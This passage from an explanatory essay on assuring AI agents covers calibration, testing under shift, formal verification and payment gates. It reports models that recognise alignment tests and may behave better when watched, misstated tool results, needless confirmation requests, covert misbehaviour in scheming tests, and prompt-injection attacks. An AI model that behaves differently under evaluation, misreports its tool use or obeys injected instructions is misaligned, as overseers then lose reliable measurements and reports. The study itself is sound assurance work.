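The shop probably cares less about lists of clauses than about wrong denials. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1, provided that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The staff choose the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next exchangeable case is then at most α. The 1 is added to allow for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 99 cases and a target of 10%, the formula allows a total loss of up to 9, which matches the nine scores above the 90th smallest.

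A common use of this is abstention, in which a system declines to answer when it is not confident enough. The refund agent could pass a request to a human whenever its confidence is below some cut-off. The loss is 1 for a wrong denial and 0 for anything else. Raising the cut-off can only turn denials into handovers, so the condition holds. To limit wrong denials to 1 in 200, the staff need a cut-off that produces no wrong denials on 199 labelled requests, or at most 9 on 1,999. Establishing the same limit with 95% confidence took 598 trials without an error. The conformal version needs fewer because it limits only the average over possible calibration sets, so some shops that follow it correctly will exceed the limit.

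The limit also applies to all requests, including those the agent passes on. If the agent answers only a tenth of them itself, 1 wrong denial in 200 requests could mean that 1 in 20 of its own answers is wrong. An agent that passes on every request meets any limit, but the shop has then paid for a system that only forwards requests.

A system can also use a checker instead of a confidence score to decide when to decline. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, studied a small language model that plans the manufacturing steps for machine parts. For the version trained on the least data, they calculated that sampling plans and discarding those the checker rejected would find correct plans that the model misses when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Their calculation uses the model's token probabilities, whereas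 conformal methods need only its outputs and some labelled cases.

### Changes in the world and in the users

If the shop starts selling in Mexico and the Spanish share of requests rises from 10% to 30%, the lists that never work in Spanish will be right 70% of the time instead of 90%, even though the agent and the threshold have not changed.

Real traffic shifts over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive OpenAI models, from August 2025 to March 2026. A judge model labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the variation.

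Williams and colleagues also compared forecasts of misbehaviour based on recent conversations with forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from the recent conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, and those from WildChat by 2.44. The age of the WildChat data may explain only part of the difference, since its users had agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to a chatbot.

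Users also respond to how the system behaves. If a customer finds a phrase that reliably produces a refund and posts it on a forum, fifty others may try it the next week. Their requests depend on how the agent answered earlier ones, so the order of requests now carries a great deal of information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates tests that use a fixed set of attacks from tests in which the attacker reads each reply and adjusts. In the adaptive tests, the attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. Resistance rates averaged over individual attempts look much better. When automated attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but at that rate an attacker who made 330 independent attempts would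 have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would probably do better by building on attempts that nearly worked.

### New versions

An update can change a system's behaviour more abruptly than a change in its users can. Williams and colleagues report that the judge found hateful content in 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 of every 100,000 replies from four successive models. Between the last two, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of misstated or invented tool results rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6. Changes in traffic may account for some of this. But a threshold calibrated on GPT-5.2 would have been a poor basis for guarantees about GPT-5.4, even though most people would call the newer model an improvement.

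An operator can cause a similar change without touching the parameters, by turning on random sampling. One version of the manufacturing planner got every test case right when it always took the highest-scoring token, but Spieker and colleagues found that it still gave more than 9% of its probability to other outputs. Some of those may be acceptable plans, but the test did not cover them, and they will start to appear as soon as sampling is on.

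### Tests that a system can recognise

A test also fails to represent real use if the system picks up on cues that it is being tested and responds differently. The clearest sign that models notice such cues is in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. OpenAI's o3 occasionally wrote sentences such as "This looks like a test of alignment", where alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

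In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, report that over one part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, explains that this part of the training used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to improve the model's capabilities. It came before any safety training and included no alignment tests, so the rise was not a side effect of practising on such tests. In many of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high, which suggests that this recognition did not by itself make the model look safer.

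Later measurements show that models now commonly recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, assuming it answers honestly.

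Williams and colleagues obtained larger differences with a single model, GPT-5.2.

| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Purpose-built tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test by a separate run of the model | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Chain of thought mentions being in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Chain of thought discusses grading or oversight | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

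The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py".

The share of tests in which models mention being tested has not risen steadily. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but 16% from its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that the rate for the later GPT-6 Astra was well above Sol's. A fall in the rate is hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, the share of samples with reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight.

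There is less evidence that recognition changes behaviour. In Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Covert misbehaviour was rarer where such awareness was more common, but differences between the test scenarios explained this. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment on that model. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, and other results changed little. The model may behave worse when it does not detect a test, or wondering about a test may be part of how it spots misuse, including in real conversations. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again described the effects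 as modest.

The known effects of a model recognising that it is being tested are small, but they are hard to measure because any measurement is itself a test. This matters most for claims that a model would not deceive or sabotage. It matters less for claims that the refund agent understands the returns policy, although the supplier should still avoid obvious signs of a test, such as naming every test customer Jane Doe.

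### Correcting for a known shift

If the shop knows how its requests will change, it can reweight the old test results. Suppose the agent wrongly denies 0.2% of English requests and 3% of Spanish ones. If one request in ten is in Spanish, the overall rate is 0.48%, just within the limit of 1 in 200. If three in ten are in Spanish, the rate is 1.04%, more than twice the limit. The staff can calculate this without new tests by giving each Spanish result a weight of 3 and each English result a weight of 7/9. Conformal prediction can use the same weights in place of equal chances for the 100 places in the ranking.

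Reweighting makes the sample less informative because a few cases carry much of the weight. In this example, the 1,000 reweighted tests are about as informative as 690 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of requests has changed and that the agent handles each kind as before. If the tests contained no Spanish requests, reweighting could not supply the missing results. It also cannot help with test recognition, because the missing cases are those in which the system detects no test.

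### Rehearsing on real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose deployment simulation, which takes its test questions from actual use. They collect users' conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A judge labels the replies, and the share with a given fault is the forecast of how common that fault will be after release. Once the model is in service, the same judge labels real replies, so anybody with access to the data can check the forecast.

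The method largely removes the cues that distinguish tests from real use. On all three measures in the table above, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

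The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though after the model's release. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation did better than assuming that nothing would change, but on average it did no better. The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the live service. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts that accurate would be useful for deciding whether to release a model, but a supplier who promised 1 wrong denial in 200 could still deliver 1 in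 80.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. Testing an agent that issues refunds, for example, requires a simulated payment system so that no real money is sent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services, a separate model trying to pick out the real session was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it was wrong 11.6% of the time.

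*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, screens its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Tools that would change anything return invented responses in the right format instead. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But it does not test delays, stored records or side effects. A refund agent could pass the screening and still pay a customer twice when the real payment system is slow to respond.

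A simulation also relies on a sample of past requests, so it misses failures too rare to appear in that sample and cannot include what people will ask once a more capable model makes new tasks possible. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI applied the method to more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for the previous model, but the OpenAI card warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

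### Recalibrating during use

Instead of forecasting a shift, an operator can keep adjusting to it. In adaptive conformal inference, the error target itself moves after every case:

new target = old target + γ × (α − e),

where e is 1 if the last list missed the right answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. An error lowers the target, so the next list is longer, and a success raises it slightly. The target cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the list contains everything and cannot be wrong, while at 1 it is empty and must be. Adding up the steps over T cases shows that the average error rate differs from α by at most about 1/(γT). With a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 requests, that is one percentage point.

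This holds for any sequence of requests, including one chosen by an adversary. But the guarantee applies to the average over time, so all the errors could fall on the same day or on the same group of customers. A margin of one percentage point is also too wide for a limit of 1 in 200. The method depends on finding out soon after each case whether the list was right, and a customer who accepts a wrongful denial never reports it. The shop would have to investigate a random sample of closed cases, which is slower and costs money.

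### Declaring a scope

The remaining option is to guarantee behaviour only for a stated set of inputs. Occasionally that set is small enough to list in full. The manufacturing planner accepts only 7,840 different descriptions of a part, so its owners could check every one instead of assuming that future parts will resemble past ones.

The refund agent's scope could be English-language requests about single-currency orders under 500 dollars, handled by version 3.1, for three months after the test. A program can check the currency, order value, version and date exactly, usually identify the language, and pass requests outside the scope to a human. It cannot check whether a request is "like last month's", so the supplier has to keep comparing the mix of incoming requests with the test set, and the promise should lapse if the two diverge.

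A guarantee with a narrow scope is easy to honour, so a supplier may be tempted to exclude whatever its agent does badly. Before signing, the shop should find out what share of last month's requests would have fallen inside the scope, and how many staff it would need to handle the rest.

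## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

The manufacturing planner accepts so few part descriptions that its owners could check every one. Nobody can check every input to a network that takes real numbers, because there are infinitely many, but a proof can cover them all by dealing with whole ranges at once. Such proofs now work well for small networks and narrow properties. Some researchers hope to extend them to what an AI system does in the world, which is a much harder problem.

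### Bounds for a whole range of inputs

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = max(0, 2x − 1), y = 1 − h.

If x can be any number from 0 to 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Replacing negative values with zero leaves h between 0 and 1, so the output y also lies between 0 and 1. This proves that y never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs. The method is called interval arithmetic, and a program can apply it to a large network layer by layer, with little more computation than running the network a few times.

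But the intervals can be far too wide. Suppose another network has two identical hidden units, both equal to max(0, 2x − 1), and outputs their difference, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range of 0 to 1, then treats the two as if they could vary independently, even though both depend on the same x. It therefore gives the difference a range of −1 to 1. These bounds are sound, since the true value lies between them, but they can't prove that the output stays below 0.1. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

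Bound propagation retains some of the lost information by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the usual lines. If the value v that enters a unit can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

a × v ≤ max(0, v) ≤ u × (v − l) / (u − l)

for any a between 0 and 1. In the example, v is 2x − 1, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is simply x. With a = 1/2, the lower line is x − 1/2. The first unit is therefore at most x and the second at least x − 1/2, which means that their difference is at most 1/2. By symmetry it is at least −1/2, so the range is half as wide as before. With a = 0 or a = 1 there would have been no improvement, and the best tools search for good values of a.

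We can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Both units output 0 when x is at most 1/2, and 2x − 1 when x is larger. In each case the network reduces to a linear formula, and the difference is exactly 0. But every unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

Nobody knows how to avoid this growth in general. Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced an early exact method in 2017, proved that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases that show where the difficulty comes from. Their designer translated logic puzzles into small networks so that each network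 can produce a certain output if and only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists have been trying to do for half a century.

The worst case does not always arise in practice. Modern verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute, and these often show that a unit stays on or stays off over the whole range, so it needs no splitting. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the range or an undecided unit into two cases and bounds each case again. Given enough time, this procedure gives an exact answer for many kinds of network. The competition measures how often it finishes within a time limit.

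### What verifiers can now handle

The most common property in these competitions is local robustness, which means a network gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of a given one. Usually, ε limits the change to each colour value separately. If ε is 2/255, an attacker may shift every value in the image by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, which few people would notice.

The organisers of the 2026 competition ran 13 programs on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 1,182 it solved. The table shows its results on five of the 24 groups of cases.

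| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generates a road image and estimates a distance from it | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
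| Classifies small images, with short time limits | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |

Proofs about the aircraft networks have become much faster. When researchers first studied these properties, some proofs took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 cases in less than two minutes each. In 47 of those cases, they found that the network does not have the property, which gives an engineer a specific input to investigate.

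The participants voted on which groups of cases would count in the main track and could set up their programs for each group, so the 94% is not the chance of success on a company's own network. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The road-image networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appeared in 18 cases, and in some of those the attacker could change only a single pixel.

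Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ε at 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. With ε at 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these images correctly, so the second network would be acceptable only where resisting tiny malicious changes matters a great deal.

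A verifier is itself a program that can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the chip that runs it rounds after each step, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold when the network runs. The organisers' long-term goal is to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. Buyers should want this too, because a short checker is much easier to trust than a large, highly optimised verifier.

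### Robustness by majority vote

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing individual units. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and takes the label that the network gives most often. The guarantee applies to this voting system, not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the noisy copies of the new image largely overlap with those of the old one, so the probability cannot fall very far. Even in the worst case, it is still at least

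Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label wins as long as this is above one half, which is the case whenever d is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

So R is a radius within which no change of any kind can alter the result.

For a large network nobody can calculate p exactly, so the operator estimates it by sampling, using the same statistics as in testing. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the zero-failure bound gives a p of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is about 2.75σ. With 10,000 copies, R rises only to about 3.43σ. The certificate covers every possible change within the radius, including those an attacker would pick, but over repeated runs up to one certificate in 20 could be false. An operator can greatly reduce that proportion by taking more samples.

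The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. But the radius is small in practice. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, then R is about 0.69 with 1,000 copies, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over an image with 150,000 colour values would move each value by less than half of one step out of 255. Turning a single pixel from pure red to pure green would be a change of 1.41, which is outside the guarantee. More noise gives a larger radius but also makes the images harder to recognise.

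### Language models, one prompt at a time

A small change to a sentence is harder to define. One group of competition cases uses a language model to turn each sentence and various rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space, then draws the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier tries to prove that a tiny network, with about 4,000 parameters, puts every point in the box into the right class. The network might, for example, have to detect that somebody is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers infinitely many points, most of which correspond to no sentence. It does not cover the language model that produced the points, or a new rewording that lands outside the box.

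Other researchers work on the language model directly, but fix the prompt and study the probabilities of its replies. The partial search by Nazeri and colleagues could give a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, but never an upper one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes both. It explores the same kind of tree of possible replies and divides the probability among replies that pass a check, replies that fail it, and branches not yet resolved. Suppose that 80% of the refund agent's probability has passed, 3% has failed and 17% is unresolved. The probability of an acceptable reply is then between 80% and 97%, whatever the unresolved branches contain. The program always expands the most likely unfinished branch next, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every branch above a given probability in fewer runs of the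 model.

The check can be any program that reads the finished reply and always gives the same verdict on it. Wadhwa and colleagues used a list of leaked email addresses, a set of rules for spotting insecure code, and a classifier for toxic language. The bounds apply to these checks' verdicts, so any security hole that the code rules miss counts as acceptable.

The tests covered five open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each task. The program classified a prompt as safe if it could prove that the model's response had at least a 90% chance of passing the check, and as risky if it could prove that the chance was lower. On the toxicity task, where the prompts were designed to provoke the models, it classified 279 of the 300 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one as safe, and could not classify the other 20. Its bounds were much tighter than those from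 sampling with the same amount of computing, and each prompt took about two minutes.

These results are impressive given the size of the models, but they are far from what the shop needs. A "safe" prompt can still produce an unacceptable reply one time in ten. The replies were also at most 32 tokens long, or about two sentences, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. Even then, the program left every branch with a probability below 1 in 1,000 unresolved, and these add up. For the smallest model, the average bounds on the toxicity task were 68% and 91%. To support a promise of 1 failure in 200, the gap between the bounds would have to be below half a percentage point. The bounds also hold only at a temperature of 1.

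This method and the partial search analyse one prompt at a time, so they don't cover "whatever a customer writes". Wadhwa and colleagues extend their method by drawing prompts at random from a defined collection and applying the Clopper-Pearson method to the verdicts. For each of the five models, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in a collection designed to extract email addresses were risky. This combines a proof about each sampled prompt with a statistical claim about the collection, and the statistical claim has the same limits as any other test.

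The method was also tried on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Sometimes a model drafted code in its reasoning that passed the security rules. The program proved that the final answer was risky anyway in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. The test used only ten prompts, so the percentages may not mean much, but they suggest that checking a model's reasoning instead of its answer can miss security risks.

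Spieker and colleagues apply a similar idea to their manufacturing planner using probabilistic model checking, an established technique for systems that move at random between a finite number of states. Here a state is the text so far, and each new token leads to another state. To keep the number of states manageable, their program cuts off tokens with a probability below 0.5%, paths with a total probability below 1 in 10,000, and anything longer than 20 steps. It then calculates the exact total probability of the remaining paths that meet a given condition, such as producing a complete plan with its operations in the right order. The true probability lies between this result and the result plus the probability of everything cut off.

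For the version of the planner with the most training data, the average probability of a well-formed plan was between 97.4% and 100%. None of the plans the program kept had operations in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues note that the 2.6% the program cut off could contain misordered plans, so the result does not prove that the planner never gets the order wrong. They also ran the program on a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas, where a single prompt took about nine minutes.

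Proofs that a language model will never produce a given text are rare for a more basic reason. Ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so any forbidden text that fits within the length limit has some chance of appearing. A verifier could at best prove that this chance is very small. The operator can change this by removing unlikely tokens before sampling or blocking the text afterwards, but the guarantee then comes at least partly from the added rule.

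### Guaranteed safe AI

All of these proofs are about a network's outputs, but people mostly care about the effects of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to guarantee that the effects are acceptable. An advanced AI system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never happens.

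They argue mainly that testing can't give enough confidence when failures would be catastrophic. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they write, while later ones, designed with a better theory, failed at a rate of less than 0.4% per decade. I think most engineers would accept the comparison, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the proposal needs. Bridge engineers achieve a low failure rate with approximate models, generous safety margins and inspections, without proving that a bridge won't fail.

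Critics object most to the world model. They argue that a proof is about symbols, and that no set of symbols describes the physical world completely. For example, proving that a DNA-printing machine will never make anything harmful would require predicting how any new sequence might affect a human body, which biologists are far from being able to do. Even a good model would need accurate data about the starting conditions.

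*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a blog post defending the approach, replies that a proof can be useful even if it depends on assumptions. A proof that a car will not crash can assume Newton's laws without proving them. Suppose, for example, that two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the one in front can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. The car behind reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 or more. The front car needs at least 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, and the rear car needs at most 10 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 43.3 metres, so a gap of 18.4 metres is always enough. This theorem remains true but no longer applies if worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4, because that car then needs 60 metres to stop and the same gap can end in a crash.

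The reply refutes the claim that proofs about physical systems are impossible or pointless. Even on this reply, somebody has to establish the assumptions by other means, such as measuring how well the brakes work and how often the sensors miss a car. This can be easier than counting crashes, because a fleet brakes far more often than it crashes. But when the assumptions have to hold with extreme reliability, the difficulty of measuring very rare failures returns. Dalrymple and colleagues mention redundant components as one way to reach very low failure rates, but the calculation assumes that the components fail independently, and that assumption failed badly in the experiment with 27 versions of one program.

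The specification raises a different problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and they suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. The blog post instead narrows the question by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules under which a car must not cause an accident, though others may still crash into it. By this standard, the death of the motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo would probably not count as a failure. That seems a reasonable way to assign blame, but a city that wants fewer deaths may want the car to do more. The post's author later added the conditions that pedestrians must not jump out where there is no crossing, and that no lightning or meteors may strike.

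The same approach works for the DNA machine. A manufacturer could prove that the machine prints only orders that have passed a screening program, and could set the program to refuse doubtful ones. This is much more realistic than proving that no product can ever hurt anyone. But the proof would show only that the machine follows the screening program, which may still approve something dangerous.

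Verifiers have made the most measurable progress of the three parts, as the competition shows, but a network with 138 million parameters is about 500 times smaller than the largest model that Wadhwa and colleagues studied. Nobody has to verify the whole model, though. The blog post suggests letting an unverified network drive while a simpler, verified program restricts what it can do, which is a form of external limit on actions. Perception remains a problem because the driving rules assume that the car knows where the pedestrians are, and a neural network usually has to work this out from camera images. No one has a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian, so the network can be verified only against partial substitutes such as local robustness.

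Critics also ask how anyone would know that the system they are using is the one the proof covers. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which parameters are running. Inspections and secure hardware might help, but the guarantee has to include them, and they can fail too.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs have always required a lot of expert labour, and AI is reducing the amount needed. For example, a team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 cases, only 56 fewer than the winner. It does not appear in the organisers' list of programs that gave incorrect answers.

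A proof's source also matters less if the proof is in a formal language. A small program can check each step, as Coq did for the busy beaver result, and reject the proof if any step is invalid. An AI system that makes mistakes, or even tries to deceive, would then have great difficulty getting a false theorem accepted. If the effort of producing proofs were the only obstacle, there would be good reason to expect guarantees for far more systems within a few years.

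A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Suppose a shop asks an AI system to prove that its refund agent never refunds an order that nobody paid for. The formal model of the shop includes the assumptions that every order has a payment and that gift orders have none. If the model contains a gift order, these two assumptions contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the theorem the shop wanted. The checker will accept the proof because each step is valid. A reviewer can catch this particular mistake by asking for an example of a shop that satisfies all the assumptions at once.

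A false assumption that contradicts nothing is harder to find. For example, a proof that the agent never pays a customer twice might rely on a model in which the payment system confirms every refund immediately. If the real system sometimes takes several minutes, the agent may try again in the meantime and pay twice, even though the proof is valid. AI could also help here by drafting the model, comparing it with the payment records and looking for cases that the staff forgot. The evidence for the assumption would then come from those records. It would be the same kind of evidence as a test result, and it would have to be collected again whenever the payment system changed.

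## Limits on what a system can do, enforced from outside

A simple, verified program can restrict software that spends money, just as it can restrict a neural network that drives a car. For payments, this program is an action gate, and its rule applies regardless of why the system chose an action.

The shop with the refund agent also uses an agent to pay its suppliers. This agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the shop's orders and sends instructions to the bank, where the shop keeps 50,000 dollars. A gate between the agent and the bank refuses any transfer above 1,000 dollars.

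The shop can therefore promise that no single transfer will exceed 1,000 dollars. Money leaves the account only when the bank receives an instruction, every instruction goes through the gate, and the gate blocks any instruction above the cap. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so it still holds if a forged invoice fools the model or the supplier replaces the model. The shop can state it without a failure rate or confidence level, which no number of tests on the agent alone could justify.

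### Why a gate can be exact

A gate can block forbidden payments despite the halting problem, because it can wait until a program attempts one and then refuse it. Amer and colleagues formalise this by modelling a rule as a set of forbidden sequences of actions. Any continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden, and doing nothing is always allowed. Before each action, the gate receives the sequence of actions so far, including the proposed one. The gate is exact if it stops every program that is about to break the rule and never stops one that is not. They prove that an exact gate exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence is forbidden.

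As with guards, such an algorithm can serve as the gate. Conversely, an exact gate gives us such an algorithm. We can feed the gate any sequence one action at a time, and the sequence is forbidden if the gate stops it and permitted if it gets to the end. When the rule is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm only has to look up each action in the list.

However, a gate that can only stop an agent can enforce no rules except those of the kind just described, according to a result by Fred Schneider that Amer and colleagues cite. It can ensure that the agent never makes a transfer above the cap, but not that the agent pays every genuine invoice, because stopping the agent cannot make it pay. A gate that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce more rules.

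### How permitted transfers add up

The cap limits the size of each transfer but not the number of transfers, so the shop can still lose everything in the account. Fifty transfers of 1,000 dollars would empty it, and an agent making one every two seconds would finish in less than two minutes. With a cap of 100 dollars, the agent would need 500 transfers and about 17 minutes. In general, losing L dollars under a cap of c dollars takes at least L/c transfers.

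To limit the total, the gate has to keep a record of earlier transfers. Suppose it also blocks any transfer that would bring the total for the past 24 hours above 5,000 dollars. This rule covers sequences of actions, and a program can check it by addition, so a gate can enforce it exactly too.

| Rule at the gate | Most that can leave the account in two minutes | In a day | In a week |
|---|---|---|---|
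| No limit | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 per transfer | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 per transfer and 5,000 in any 24 hours | 5,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 |

The second limit changes the guarantee from a cap on each payment to a cap on how fast the shop can lose money. If the staff check the account every day and stop any fraud they find, a fraudster can take up to 5,000 dollars before they notice, or up to 35,000 if they check once a week. The shop may also want a monthly limit, since otherwise a thief could empty the account in a little over nine days.

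The exact wording of the limit matters. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can send 5,000 dollars at 11:59 and another 5,000 two minutes later. If the limit applies to each agent and the shop runs ten agents on one account, together they can empty it in a day. Attaching the limit to the account is safer, since the account is what the shop wants to protect.

The gate must also add each transfer to the total on approval, without waiting for the bank to confirm. Suppose the day's total is 4,000 dollars and two requests for 1,000 arrive at once. If the gate checks both before recording either, it will approve both, and the total will reach 6,000. Programmers know how to prevent this, but the promise holds only if they have done so.

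Stricter limits also delay legitimate payments. If genuine invoices for 12,000 dollars fall due on the last day of the month, the agent can pay less than half of them that day. Somebody has to pay the rest by hand or explain the delay to the suppliers.

### When the harm is in a text

The payment agent can also write to suppliers. Suppose it sends one of them the message "Please ship another 20,000 dollars' worth of kettles, and we will pay on delivery". No money has moved and neither limit applies, but the shop may now owe 20,000 dollars.

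The gate can stop the action "send email", so the shop could forbid emails altogether. But the shop wants the agent to send ordinary questions about invoices, and objects only to some messages. Amer and colleagues prove that a gate that must distinguish between messages has the same difficulty as a guard on text. For any text, the sequence "write this text, then deliver it" is forbidden exactly when the text is, so an exact gate for deliveries would also decide which texts are forbidden. No algorithm can do that for an undecidable policy.

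Even if the shop's policy is decidable, in practice the gate would need a fallible judge to interpret each message. Watching every action doesn't help, because sending a harmless message is the same action as sending a ruinous one.

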